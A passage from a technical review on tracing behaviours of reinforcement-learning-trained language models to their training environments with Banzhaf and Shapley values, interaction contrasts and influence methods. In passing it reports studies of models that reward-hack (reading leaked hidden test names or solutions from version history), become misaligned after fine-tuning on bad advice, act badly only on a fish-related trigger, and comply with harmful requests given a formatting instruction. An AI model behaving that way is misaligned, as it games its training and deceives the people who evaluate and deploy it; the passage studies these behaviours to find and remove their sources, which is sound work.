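Mathematics lowered the score by 3.2 points and puzzles raised it by 3.9, but together they lowered it by 22.6. Adding programming tasks prevented nearly all the damage. These eight scores give the domains the following values:

| Domain | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
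|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −1.2 | −5.7 | −7.5 |
| Puzzles | −1.4 | −2.2 | −4.0 |
| Programming | 28.7 | 14.1 | 12.4 |

Leave-one-out makes mathematics and puzzles look almost harmless, because programming is always present when either is removed. The Banzhaf value includes cases without programming, but it makes puzzles look mildly harmful in general, even though they did serious harm only when mathematics was present and programming was absent.

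The drop is much larger than the seed differences in the previous section. Training settings don't explain it either, since the mathematics run and the run with mathematics and puzzles used the same ones. But the score on one of the two programming tests rose slightly before it fell, so the size of the effect depends on when training stops.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science or instruction-following alone left a model's tool-use score at about 50, where it started. Training on tool use alone raised the score to 59.1, and training on all five domains raised it to 60.7. The other domains may help only when the model also trains on tool use, but the 1.6-point gain could be noise from the random seed or a result of the mixed run's extra training steps.

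Some joint effects involve an earlier stage of training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems set in different everyday contexts. Reinforcement learning carried the models' skills over to another context when that context made up at least 1 per cent of the pre-training data, but not when it made up 0.1 per cent or less.

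In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve longer chains of problems only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Being able to solve the individual problems wasn't enough, although the paper notes that another study found it was.

In a study of environments, every run usually starts from the same checkpoint, so the data used to train that checkpoint are always present. An environment therefore gets full credit for an effect that it produces only with their help. The earlier data can also get too little credit. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing data for the stage before reinforcement learning by the skills that reinforcement learning can later build on. Benchmark scores measured before reinforcement learning would miss this contribution.

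*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) has an example of redundancy. Its starting model gave aligned answers to more than 95 per cent of the test questions. After fine-tuning on any one of three datasets of wrong advice, about cars, careers or education, the model gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time. Each dataset alone therefore raised the misalignment rate by more than 35 percentage points. The three effects can't simply add up, because the total would exceed 100 per cent.

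### The best inclusion probability for each kind of effect

A higher inclusion probability $w$ makes it more likely that all the partners in a joint effect are present. But it also leaves fewer runs without the environment under valuation, and the developer needs those for comparison. With $M$ runs and sample reuse, seed noise gives the estimated value a variance of $\sigma^2/[Mw(1-w)]$. For a joint effect of size 1, the squared distance of the value from zero, in standard deviations, is

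$$z^2=\frac{M}{\sigma^2}\,w^{2k-1}(1-w).$$

This is largest at $w=1-\frac{1}{2k}$. For a redundant effect, $w$ and $1-w$ swap places, and the best choice is $w=\frac{1}{2k}$.

The table compares the number of runs needed at the best $w$ for a joint effect with the number needed at $w=1/2$:

| Environments involved | Best $w$ for a joint effect | Runs needed if the effect is joint | Runs needed if it is redundant |
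|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 1.7 times fewer | 5.3 times more |
| 3 | 5/6 | 4.3 times fewer | 146 times more |
| 4 | 7/8 | 12.6 times fewer | about 9,400 times more |

These figures leave out sampling error, and including it can increase the benefit. In the four-environment example with $\sigma=0.05$, moving from $w=1/2$ to $5/6$ cuts the runs needed to detect B by a factor of about nine, because B's value rises from 0.10 to 0.28 while the variance of its estimate falls slightly. Li and Yu's formula would miss this gain because it sets $w$ from the noise alone.

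### When the kind of effect is unknown

A developer investigating a new behaviour usually won't know whether its cause is joint or redundant. Whichever case is less favourable at a given $w$ has

$$z^2=\frac{M}{\sigma^2}\,w(1-w)\,\min(w,1-w)^{2k-2}.$$

Both $w(1-w)$ and $\min(w,1-w)$ are largest at $w=1/2$. The Banzhaf value therefore gives a better guarantee than any other single inclusion probability, and the developer doesn't need to know $k$. This argument assumes ordinary random noise, not an adversary, and it covers effects that fall outside Wang and Jia's theorem.

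The guarantee is weak when many players are involved. In one of Lin and colleagues' poisoning tests, randomly removing up to half the training data did not change the model's score for the attacker's label. The score changed only when between about 10 and 50 per cent of the data remained. One more poisoned image therefore makes almost no difference to the full set, and probably little to a random half. Lin and colleagues recommend using several inclusion probabilities because they couldn't know the important range in advance.

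Splitting the runs this way can also work better for smaller groups. Suppose a developer does half the runs at $w=5/6$ and half at $w=1/6$, and computes a separate value from each half. Detecting a three-way effect of either kind then takes less than half as many runs in total as at $w=1/2$. But detecting a two-way effect takes about 1.3 times as many. Detecting the effect of an environment that acts alone takes 3.6 times as many if the developer uses either value by itself, or 1.8 times as many if they average the two. The developer also has to check two values for each environment, but comparing them helps show whether its effect is joint or redundant.

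The Shapley value, which averages over all inclusion probabilities, gives each environment $1/k$ in both cases, which is more than the Banzhaf value gives when $k$ is at least 3. Suppose a developer with 20 environments wants to distinguish one that takes part in the effect from one that does nothing. With sample reuse, and ignoring sampling error, the Shapley value needs 1.6 times as many runs as the Banzhaf value does for a two-way effect, but about 9 per cent fewer than the Banzhaf value does for a three-way effect and 59 per cent fewer for a four-way effect. The argument for $w=1/2$ is therefore a reason to prefer the Banzhaf value to other weighted Banzhaf values, but not to every semivalue.

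### The same Banzhaf values from different causes

In the four-environment example, A adds 0.10 to the rate of bad behaviour, and B, C and D add 0.40 only when all three are present. All four have a Banzhaf value of 0.10. They would have the same values if any one of B, C and D were enough to add the 0.40, or if each of the three simply added 0.10. The consequences of removing environments would be very different:

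| How B, C and D act | Rate with all four | Reduction from removing B | Reduction from removing B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 if all three are present | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 if any one is present | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 each | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

More runs would make the estimates more precise but would not break the tie. If A added 0.12 instead of 0.10, a large enough study would reliably rank it first, even though B, C and D together would still cause most of the behaviour. A developer who trusted this ranking would remove A and lower the rate from 0.52 to 0.40, whereas removing B would lower it to 0.12.

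Any method that gives each environment a single score, not only the Banzhaf value, loses this information, because sixteen rates can't be recovered from four scores. The Shapley value of B, for example, is 0.133 whether the effect is joint or redundant. A developer who suspects that a combination of environments matters therefore needs to measure combinations.

### Contrasts between pairs

The simplest measure of a combination is the *pair contrast*, the average over coalitions $S$ of the other players of

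$$U(S\cup\{i,j\})-U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S\cup\{j\})+U(S).$$

The contrast for two environments is positive if their effect together is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if it is smaller. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of interaction synergistic and the second redundant in *ProxySPEX*. If a fair coin flip decides whether each other environment is included, the contrast for B and C is $+0.20$ when the effect needs all of B, C and D, $-0.20$ when any one of them can cause it, and zero when each environment acts separately.

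The developer can estimate these contrasts from the same runs as the Banzhaf values, by comparing the runs with both environments, only the first, only the second, and neither. Each of these four groups contains about $M/4$ runs, so seed noise gives the contrast a variance of $16\sigma^2/M$, compared with $4\sigma^2/M$ for a Banzhaf value. Detecting a contrast therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting a Banzhaf value of the same size.

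When an effect is purely joint or redundant, the contrast is twice each environment's Banzhaf value, which makes up for the extra noise. But 20 environments form 190 pairs, so more pairs than single environments will look important by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5 per cent, the developer would have to raise the threshold from about 3.0 standard deviations for 20 single values to 3.65 for 190 contrasts, which takes about 1.5 times as many runs. The same 20 environments also form 1,140 groups of three.

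Before searching for combinations, a developer can estimate how much of the variation between coalitions the single-player scores don't explain. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove that the error of the best linear fit equals the combined contribution of all interactions. In the four-environment example, this error is half of the variance between coalitions.

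Their method for estimating the error doesn't require the fit itself:

1. Draw a random coalition, and make a second one by redrawing the membership of some of its players.
2. Train a model on each coalition and multiply the two utilities.
3. Average the product over many such pairs, and repeat with different amounts of redrawing.
4. Use the way the average product changes to separate single-player effects from interactions.

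The number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of players. If the two models have independent seeds, seed noise also averages out of the product.

Saunshi and colleagues also show that some interactions depend on the scale of the utility. In their example, a probability follows an S-shaped curve as more of a group of training points is included. Near the top of a steep curve, removing one point barely changes the probability, but removing many makes it fall sharply. On the log-odds scale, the points' effects add up. Measuring a behaviour in log-odds could therefore simplify some studies, but it wouldn't remove a strict requirement for B, C and D to be present together.

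ProxySPEX searches for the interactions themselves by fitting decision trees to the results from random coalitions. It relies on the assumption that large groups rarely interact unless smaller groups within them also do, which holds for the joint effect of B, C and D. Butler and colleagues tested it by hiding parts of a model's input. As they added evaluations, ProxySPEX continued to improve, while a regression on single players stopped improving. They also used it to find interactions between training images. The smallest budget in their input tests would correspond to about 170 training runs for 20 environments.

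### What a low score shows

A precisely estimated Banzhaf value near zero means that an environment has little effect on the measured behaviour when averaged over random mixes of the other environments, but it may still have a large effect in the full mix. For example, if an effect of 0.40 occurs only when five environments are all present, each has a Banzhaf value of 0.025, although removing any one of them from the full mix would eliminate the effect. The value can also be near zero because positive effects in some mixes cancel negative effects in others.

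A leave-one-out value near zero means that removing the environment from the current mix would change little, but it might still cause the behaviour if the developer later removed the other environments.

Neither value reflects behaviour that the tests don't measure. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a mix of 80 per cent harmless recipes and 20 per cent poisonous fish recipes appeared aligned in standard tests, but behaved badly when the prompt mentioned fish or the sea. Using only the standard tests could give the fish recipes a value near zero.

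## Planning a study that traces a behaviour to environments

No published study appears to have computed Banzhaf or weighted Banzhaf values for reinforcement learning environments. Researchers use Shapley values in reinforcement learning, but with players other than environments. In *Compositional RL* (2026) the players are models that work together, and in *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) they are candidate answers that share a reward. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) reviews work that divides rewards among agents, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Shapley values to explain a trained agent's behaviour.

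A developer who wants to trace a behaviour to environments therefore has to combine methods that researchers tested on other problems:

1. Choose the measure of the behaviour before training anything.
2. Train a few coalitions twice each to estimate the seed noise $\sigma$, and work out how many runs the study needs.
3. For each run, flip a fair coin for every environment and train once on those whose coins land heads.
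4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the measured behaviour from which environments were present. The coefficients are the estimated Banzhaf values.
5. Calculate intervals, and use a permutation test to decide which values are larger than chance would produce.
6. Retrain the full mix with and without the environments that the test picks out.

### Fixing the measure and estimating the noise

The measure includes the test tasks, the number of test rollouts, the scale (such as a rate or its log-odds) and the training step at which testing happens. If a developer doesn't fix these in advance, their later choices can determine the ranking. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked nine ways of selecting or weighting training data by their average over 12 benchmarks in mathematics, logic and science, and then by six benchmarks that were mostly mathematics. The two rankings had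 a correlation of −0.33, even though the trained models were the same.

The number of runs needed is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so an error in the pilot's estimate of $\sigma^2$ changes the estimated number of runs. If a pilot with ten pairs of runs gives an estimate of 104 runs, the study might need anywhere from about 63 to 155.

Some behaviours vary much more from one training run to the next than others. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small language model to answer one nonsense word with another. Three runs with identical settings produced models that did so on 100, 40 and 70 per cent of 20 test prompts, a standard deviation of 0.30. With that much noise, measuring an effect of 0.05 to within a third of its size would take about 1,300 runs.

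### Keeping training length comparable

Removing an environment leaves a gap in the training schedule, and the developer has to decide how to fill it. Each choice gives the values a different meaning:

| Rule | What stays the same in every run | Question the value answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | total training steps | What if the developer replaces this environment with more of the others? |
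| Fixed exposure | steps on each environment present | What if the developer drops this environment and trains for less time? |
| Filler | both | What if the developer replaces this environment with harmless tasks? |

Suppose one of eight environments, X, causes a behaviour at a rate of 0.4 times its share of training, and the other seven have no effect. If the total amount of training is fixed and split equally among the included environments, X has a Banzhaf value of about 0.10. Each of the others has a value of about −0.014, because adding one leaves less training for X. If filler replaces each environment that is left out, X gets one eighth of the training whenever it is included, so its value is 0.05 and the others' values are zero.

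Fixed exposure halves the average length of a run, and so halves the compute. But it can give an environment credit only for making the run longer, since a model is more likely to discover an exploit if it trains for more steps. Filler avoids this problem and suits a search for the source of a behaviour, provided the filler tasks are harmless. A fixed total suits a developer who wants to know how to allocate a set training budget. Liang and colleagues used this rule to compare mixtures of domains, training every run for 300 steps.

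### From training runs to a list of suspects

The developer can draw coalitions in pairs, as Liu and colleagues do in Kernel Banzhaf, with the second coalition containing exactly the environments missing from the first. Each environment is then present in exactly half the runs. Pairing also removes the error from interactions between two environments. If B and C are both present in one coalition, they are both absent from the other, so their interaction shifts both results equally and cancels when the regression compares them. Interactions among three environments don't cancel.

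With a linear fit and fair coin flips, Witter and colleagues' regression correction is exactly zero, so the coefficients need no adjustment. Decision trees do need the correction, but a linear fit is safer with only about 100 runs.

To estimate confidence intervals, the developer can resample whole runs (or whole pairs) with replacement, refit the regression each time and see how much the coefficients vary. Resampling individual test answers would make the intervals too narrow. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking, averaged four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition but resampled test answers pooled across those runs. Its intervals therefore describe the models it trained, not the range of results new training runs would give.

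The permutation test allows for the fact that, among many environments, one will often look important by chance:

1. Shuffle the measured results among the runs, leaving the coalitions as they are.
2. Refit the regression and record the largest coefficient, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Flag an environment if its real coefficient is larger than 95 per cent of the recorded ones.

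With eight environments, the threshold is about 2.7 standard errors, compared with 2.0 for a single environment chosen in advance. One environment with a very large effect raises the threshold for the rest, because the shuffled results include the variation it causes. The developer can subtract that environment's fitted effect and repeat the test on the others.

Nautiyal's work includes a good template for the final check. In an earlier version of the nonsense-word experiment, retraining without the rollouts that had earned a bonus for the behaviour lowered the behaviour's rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points with three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change the rate with any seed. For environments, the control would be to retrain without one that the study found harmless.

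### How many runs eight environments need

Suppose a developer has eight environments and wants to detect effects as small as 0.05, with a noise level of $\sigma=0.085$. A between-run standard deviation of 0.08 and 200 test rollouts produce this noise level when the behaviour occurs 20 per cent of the time. The developer wants an effect of 0.05 to be at least three standard errors from zero, so the standard error must be at most $0.05/3\approx0.0167$.

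A Banzhaf value has variance $4\sigma^2/M$, which gives

$$M=\frac{4\times0.085^2}{0.0167^2}\approx104.$$

Leave-one-out compares each reduced mix with the full mix, and all eight comparisons can share the same full-mix runs. The best division of runs gives the full mix $\sqrt n$ times as many as each reduced mix. Each value then has variance $(1+\sqrt n)^2\sigma^2/M$, so the study needs about 381 runs, roughly 100 on the full mix and 35 on each of the eight reduced mixes.

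The gap between the number of runs needed for leave-one-out and for Banzhaf values grows with the number of environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which developers fixed problems in 114 environment repositories. With 114 players and the same target, leave-one-out would need about 3,550 runs. The Banzhaf formula would still give 104, but a regression needs roughly one extra run per player, so the total would be about 220. With eight environments, the regression adds about 10 runs, or 20 if the developer draws coalitions in opposite pairs.

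The estimate of 104 runs holds only if the regression removes all the variation between coalitions. If each of the eight environments has an effect of 0.05 and the developer skips the regression, the study needs about 167 runs. If the developer uses the regression but interactions leave an unexplained standard deviation of 0.05 between coalitions, the study needs about 140.

With eight environments, the developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by training on all 128 coalitions that contain an even number of environments. The main effects are then uncorrelated with one another and with nearly all the interactions. Choosing half the coalitions this way gave a wrong value for A in the earlier example with four environments, but with eight, only an effect that depends on at least seven environments could cause such an error. The standard error is 0.015, slightly below the target.

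Even if all the assumptions hold, a study sized so that a true effect of 0.05 equals three standard errors would detect that effect only about 61 per cent of the time against a threshold of 2.7 standard errors. Raising this to 80 per cent takes about 150 runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* recommends choosing the number of runs with this kind of calculation, and warns that the error rates can be inaccurate when the tests' assumptions fail. Those assumptions may well fail here if the behaviour develops in some runs and not in others.

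The cost depends on the price of each run in the study compared with the full training run that produced the model:

| Cost of one study run, as a share of the full run | Banzhaf, 104 runs | Leave-one-out, 381 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 104 full runs | 381 full runs |
| 5% | 5.2 | 19 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Almost no developer could repeat the full training of a large model 104 times. Even the eight-billion-parameter model that Khatri and colleagues trained took about 16,000 GPU-hours per run, so 104 runs would take about 1.7 million. Shorter runs on smaller models are more realistic. Liang and colleagues' study included 591 such runs, most on models with eight billion parameters or fewer.

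### Smaller models and shorter runs

A smaller model may not learn the same behaviours from the same environments. Liang and colleagues tested whether it helps to drop the training problems that a model nearly always or almost never solves. Compared with using all the problems, this changed the average score as follows:

| Model size, billions of parameters | Seeds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
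| 1.5 | 3 | −0.83 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.79 |
| 7 | 12 | +0.08 |
| 14 | 3 | +1.20 |

A developer who relied on the two smallest models would have rejected a method that may help the largest. However, the 95 per cent interval for the 7-billion-parameter model ran from −0.67 to 0.82 even with 12 seeds, so chance could explain the change of sign in the other rows. A small model's Banzhaf values won't help explain the large model if the small model doesn't show the behaviour when trained on the full mix, which a developer can test.

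Another way to save compute is to start every run from the same checkpoint partway through the original training and train briefly on different coalitions. If each continuation uses 1 per cent of the compute of the full run, about 100 continuations use as much as the original training. But the values measure only what each environment adds after the checkpoint. If the model learned the behaviour earlier, removing the responsible environment from the continuation may have no effect, so the continuations should start before the behaviour appears.

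An effect can also appear to have the wrong direction in a short continuation. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, removed single samples from the training of an agent learning to land a simulated spacecraft, and followed the effects over several rounds. Some samples that looked harmful after one round were beneficial in the long run. Whole environments might behave differently from single samples, but the developer can run a few continuations for much longer and check whether the ranking holds.

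### Common seeds across coalitions

Using the same seed for two coalitions can make their comparison more precise. If runs with the same seed have outcomes with correlation $\rho$, the difference between two runs has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

instead of $2\sigma^2$. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, derives the general version for unequal variances. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed. As *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out, the benefit disappears if the correlation is zero, and by the formula a negative correlation makes the comparison worse.

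Setting one seed for the whole program may not be enough to match two runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of two agents whose networks differ in size. The agents draw different quantities of random numbers when they start, so everything random after that differs too. Using a separate random number generator for each part of the experiment fixes this. In a study of environments, each environment should have its own generator, so that removing one environment doesn't change which tasks the model gets from the others.

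Even so, runs that share a seed may diverge, as Reveron-Fonseca's agents did. Liang and colleagues compared 11 training methods with their controls, using 12 matched seeds for each. Their published intervals imply that correlations between runs sharing a seed ranged from about −0.6 to 0.5 and averaged only about 0.1. Each correlation is based on just 12 pairs, so the results are compatible with no benefit from matching seeds.

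Matching seeds takes no extra compute, but the developer shouldn't count on it to reduce the number of runs. Using a single seed for the entire study would be risky, because early luck with one environment's exploit could recur in many runs and inflate that environment's value. Using many seeds, each for a small group of coalitions, is better.

### Attribution from a single reinforcement learning run

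Other methods avoid retraining by examining the updates in one training run. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents one for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of the model's actions and updating the model on that batch. The method calculates the gradient for each recorded action, the direction in which that record pushes the model's parameters, and compares it with the direction that would make a chosen behaviour more likely or raise the expected reward. A record's score is positive if the two directions agree and negative if they conflict.

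Records with very negative scores tended to be ones where PPO had misjudged how good the action was. In games and simulated control tasks, removing records with negative scores let training match ordinary PPO in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds. When Hu and colleagues used the method to make a language model less toxic, training took about a quarter of the time. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also reports better results than ordinary PPO after filtering a language model's rollouts by estimated influence.

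Adding up the scores of all the records from one environment would not give a leave-one-out or Banzhaf value. The scores cover only one round, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear interpretation in terms of what would have happened without the data. They also found that removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, probably because the records' influences don't simply add up.

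Liu, Tang and colleagues extended the approach to cover several rounds. They estimate how removing one sample would change the final model, both through later updates and through the new data that the altered model would collect. To test the estimates, they removed groups of samples, retrained, and compared the actual and predicted effects. On two simulated robots, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later training. Noise in the retraining may partly explain why the correlations fall so far short of 1. Filtering with the scores still reduced the number of rollouts needed by an average of 43 per cent, but correlations this low are a weak basis for attributing a behaviour to an environment.

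When a model influences which data it is later trained on, removing one piece of training data can change the data that follow. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to ask what would have happened without that piece. One keeps all the later data as they were, and the other lets the altered model collect new data. The paper gives an example in which the two answers have opposite signs. It also proves that, in general, knowing how the model would respond to every possible fixed set of later data isn't enough to determine the second answer.

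Liu, Tang and colleagues found that including the change in later data hardly affected their correlations, but their test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the altered model had one chance to collect different data. The spread of an exploit over many rounds would depend much more on this feedback, which retraining on coalitions includes automatically.

Nautiyal tested whether such methods can find the rollouts that taught a known behaviour. In the nonsense-word experiment, the standard gradient methods picked out the responsible rollouts more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, did about as well, so the methods had mostly identified the steps at which the model learned anything.

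Nautiyal then tested whether one of the methods could tell rollouts with the behaviour from others in the same group, after controlling for fluency. The method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three training runs, where 0.5 is chance. Its score on the second run fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when Nautiyal sampled new rollouts from the same model, so single-run attribution is noisy too. Averaging over all the rollouts from an environment might help, but Nautiyal didn't test that.

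### Reconstructing coalitions for preference training

Preference training shows a model pairs of better and worse answers and makes the better ones more likely. The data are fixed in advance, which allows a much larger saving. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, train one model on each source of preference data and calculate what every coalition would have produced. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the starting model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_i(y\mid x)$ the probability after training on source $i$ alone. The reconstructed score of an answer for coalition $S$ is

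$$\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\sum_{i\in S}\left[\log\pi_i(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\right].$$

Each source in a coalition adds its own change to an answer's log-probability. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues prove that the resulting scores rank the answers to a prompt exactly as the coalition's model would, if training goes through the sources one after another and reaches the best possible solution each time. With nine sources, this takes nine training runs instead of 511. They used the scores to compute Shapley values, but the same scores would also give Banzhaf values.

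Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so the reconstructions were compared with models actually trained on three, six or nine sources. For four base models, the error was at most twice the ordinary difference between two training runs with different seeds.

The method can score a fixed list of answers but can't generate new ones, so it can't show how a coalition's model would act over a long task. It also describes training on one source after another, which may differ from training on a mixture. Finally, it gives each source a fixed effect on the log-probabilities, whatever other sources are present, so it would miss a behaviour that the model learns only from a combination of sources.

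Seed noise also works differently here because each source has only one training run, and chance variation in that run affects the score of every coalition that contains the source. Averaging over more coalitions doesn't reduce this error, so the Banzhaf value loses much of its advantage. To reduce it, the developer would have to repeat the nine runs with new seeds.

None of this applies directly to reinforcement learning, where a model's answers determine its later training data. But tracing a behaviour to preference data can be practical. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a version of the open language model OLMo 2 that complied with harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The version before preference training refused the same requests. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes OLMo, describes how its public training data helped Goodfire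 trace the behaviour. Goodfire's method uses probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity.

### When a semivalue study is the wrong tool

If there is only one suspect, the developer should train the full mix with and without it. With 52 runs of each kind ($M=104$ in total), the difference has a variance of $4\sigma^2/M$, the same as a Banzhaf value from 104 runs. The Banzhaf study measures all eight environments at that precision, but a developer with one suspect doesn't need the other seven values. The direct comparison also measures the suspect's effect in the mix the developer uses, with no error from sampling coalitions. If the effect is large, the comparison can use far fewer runs. An effect of 0.5 with $\sigma=0.085$ would be about four standard errors from zero after one run of each kind.

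When researchers suspect two environments of causing the behaviour, they need four mixes: the full mix, the mix without the first environment, the mix without the second, and the mix without both. Splitting the runs equally among them shows each environment's effect and how the two interact. All other environments stay in every mix.

Reading the rollouts may make retraining unnecessary. *Avalon-M1* describes an audit of rollouts throughout training that led to 305 fixes. In one set of programming tasks, the feedback revealed the names of hidden tests. In another, the model could find the correct solution in the code's version history. An audit like this finds flaws worth fixing whether or not they caused a particular behaviour. A semivalue study is more useful when the behaviour is established, the audit has found many possible sources or none, and the developer can do at least a hundred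 short runs in which the behaviour still appears.
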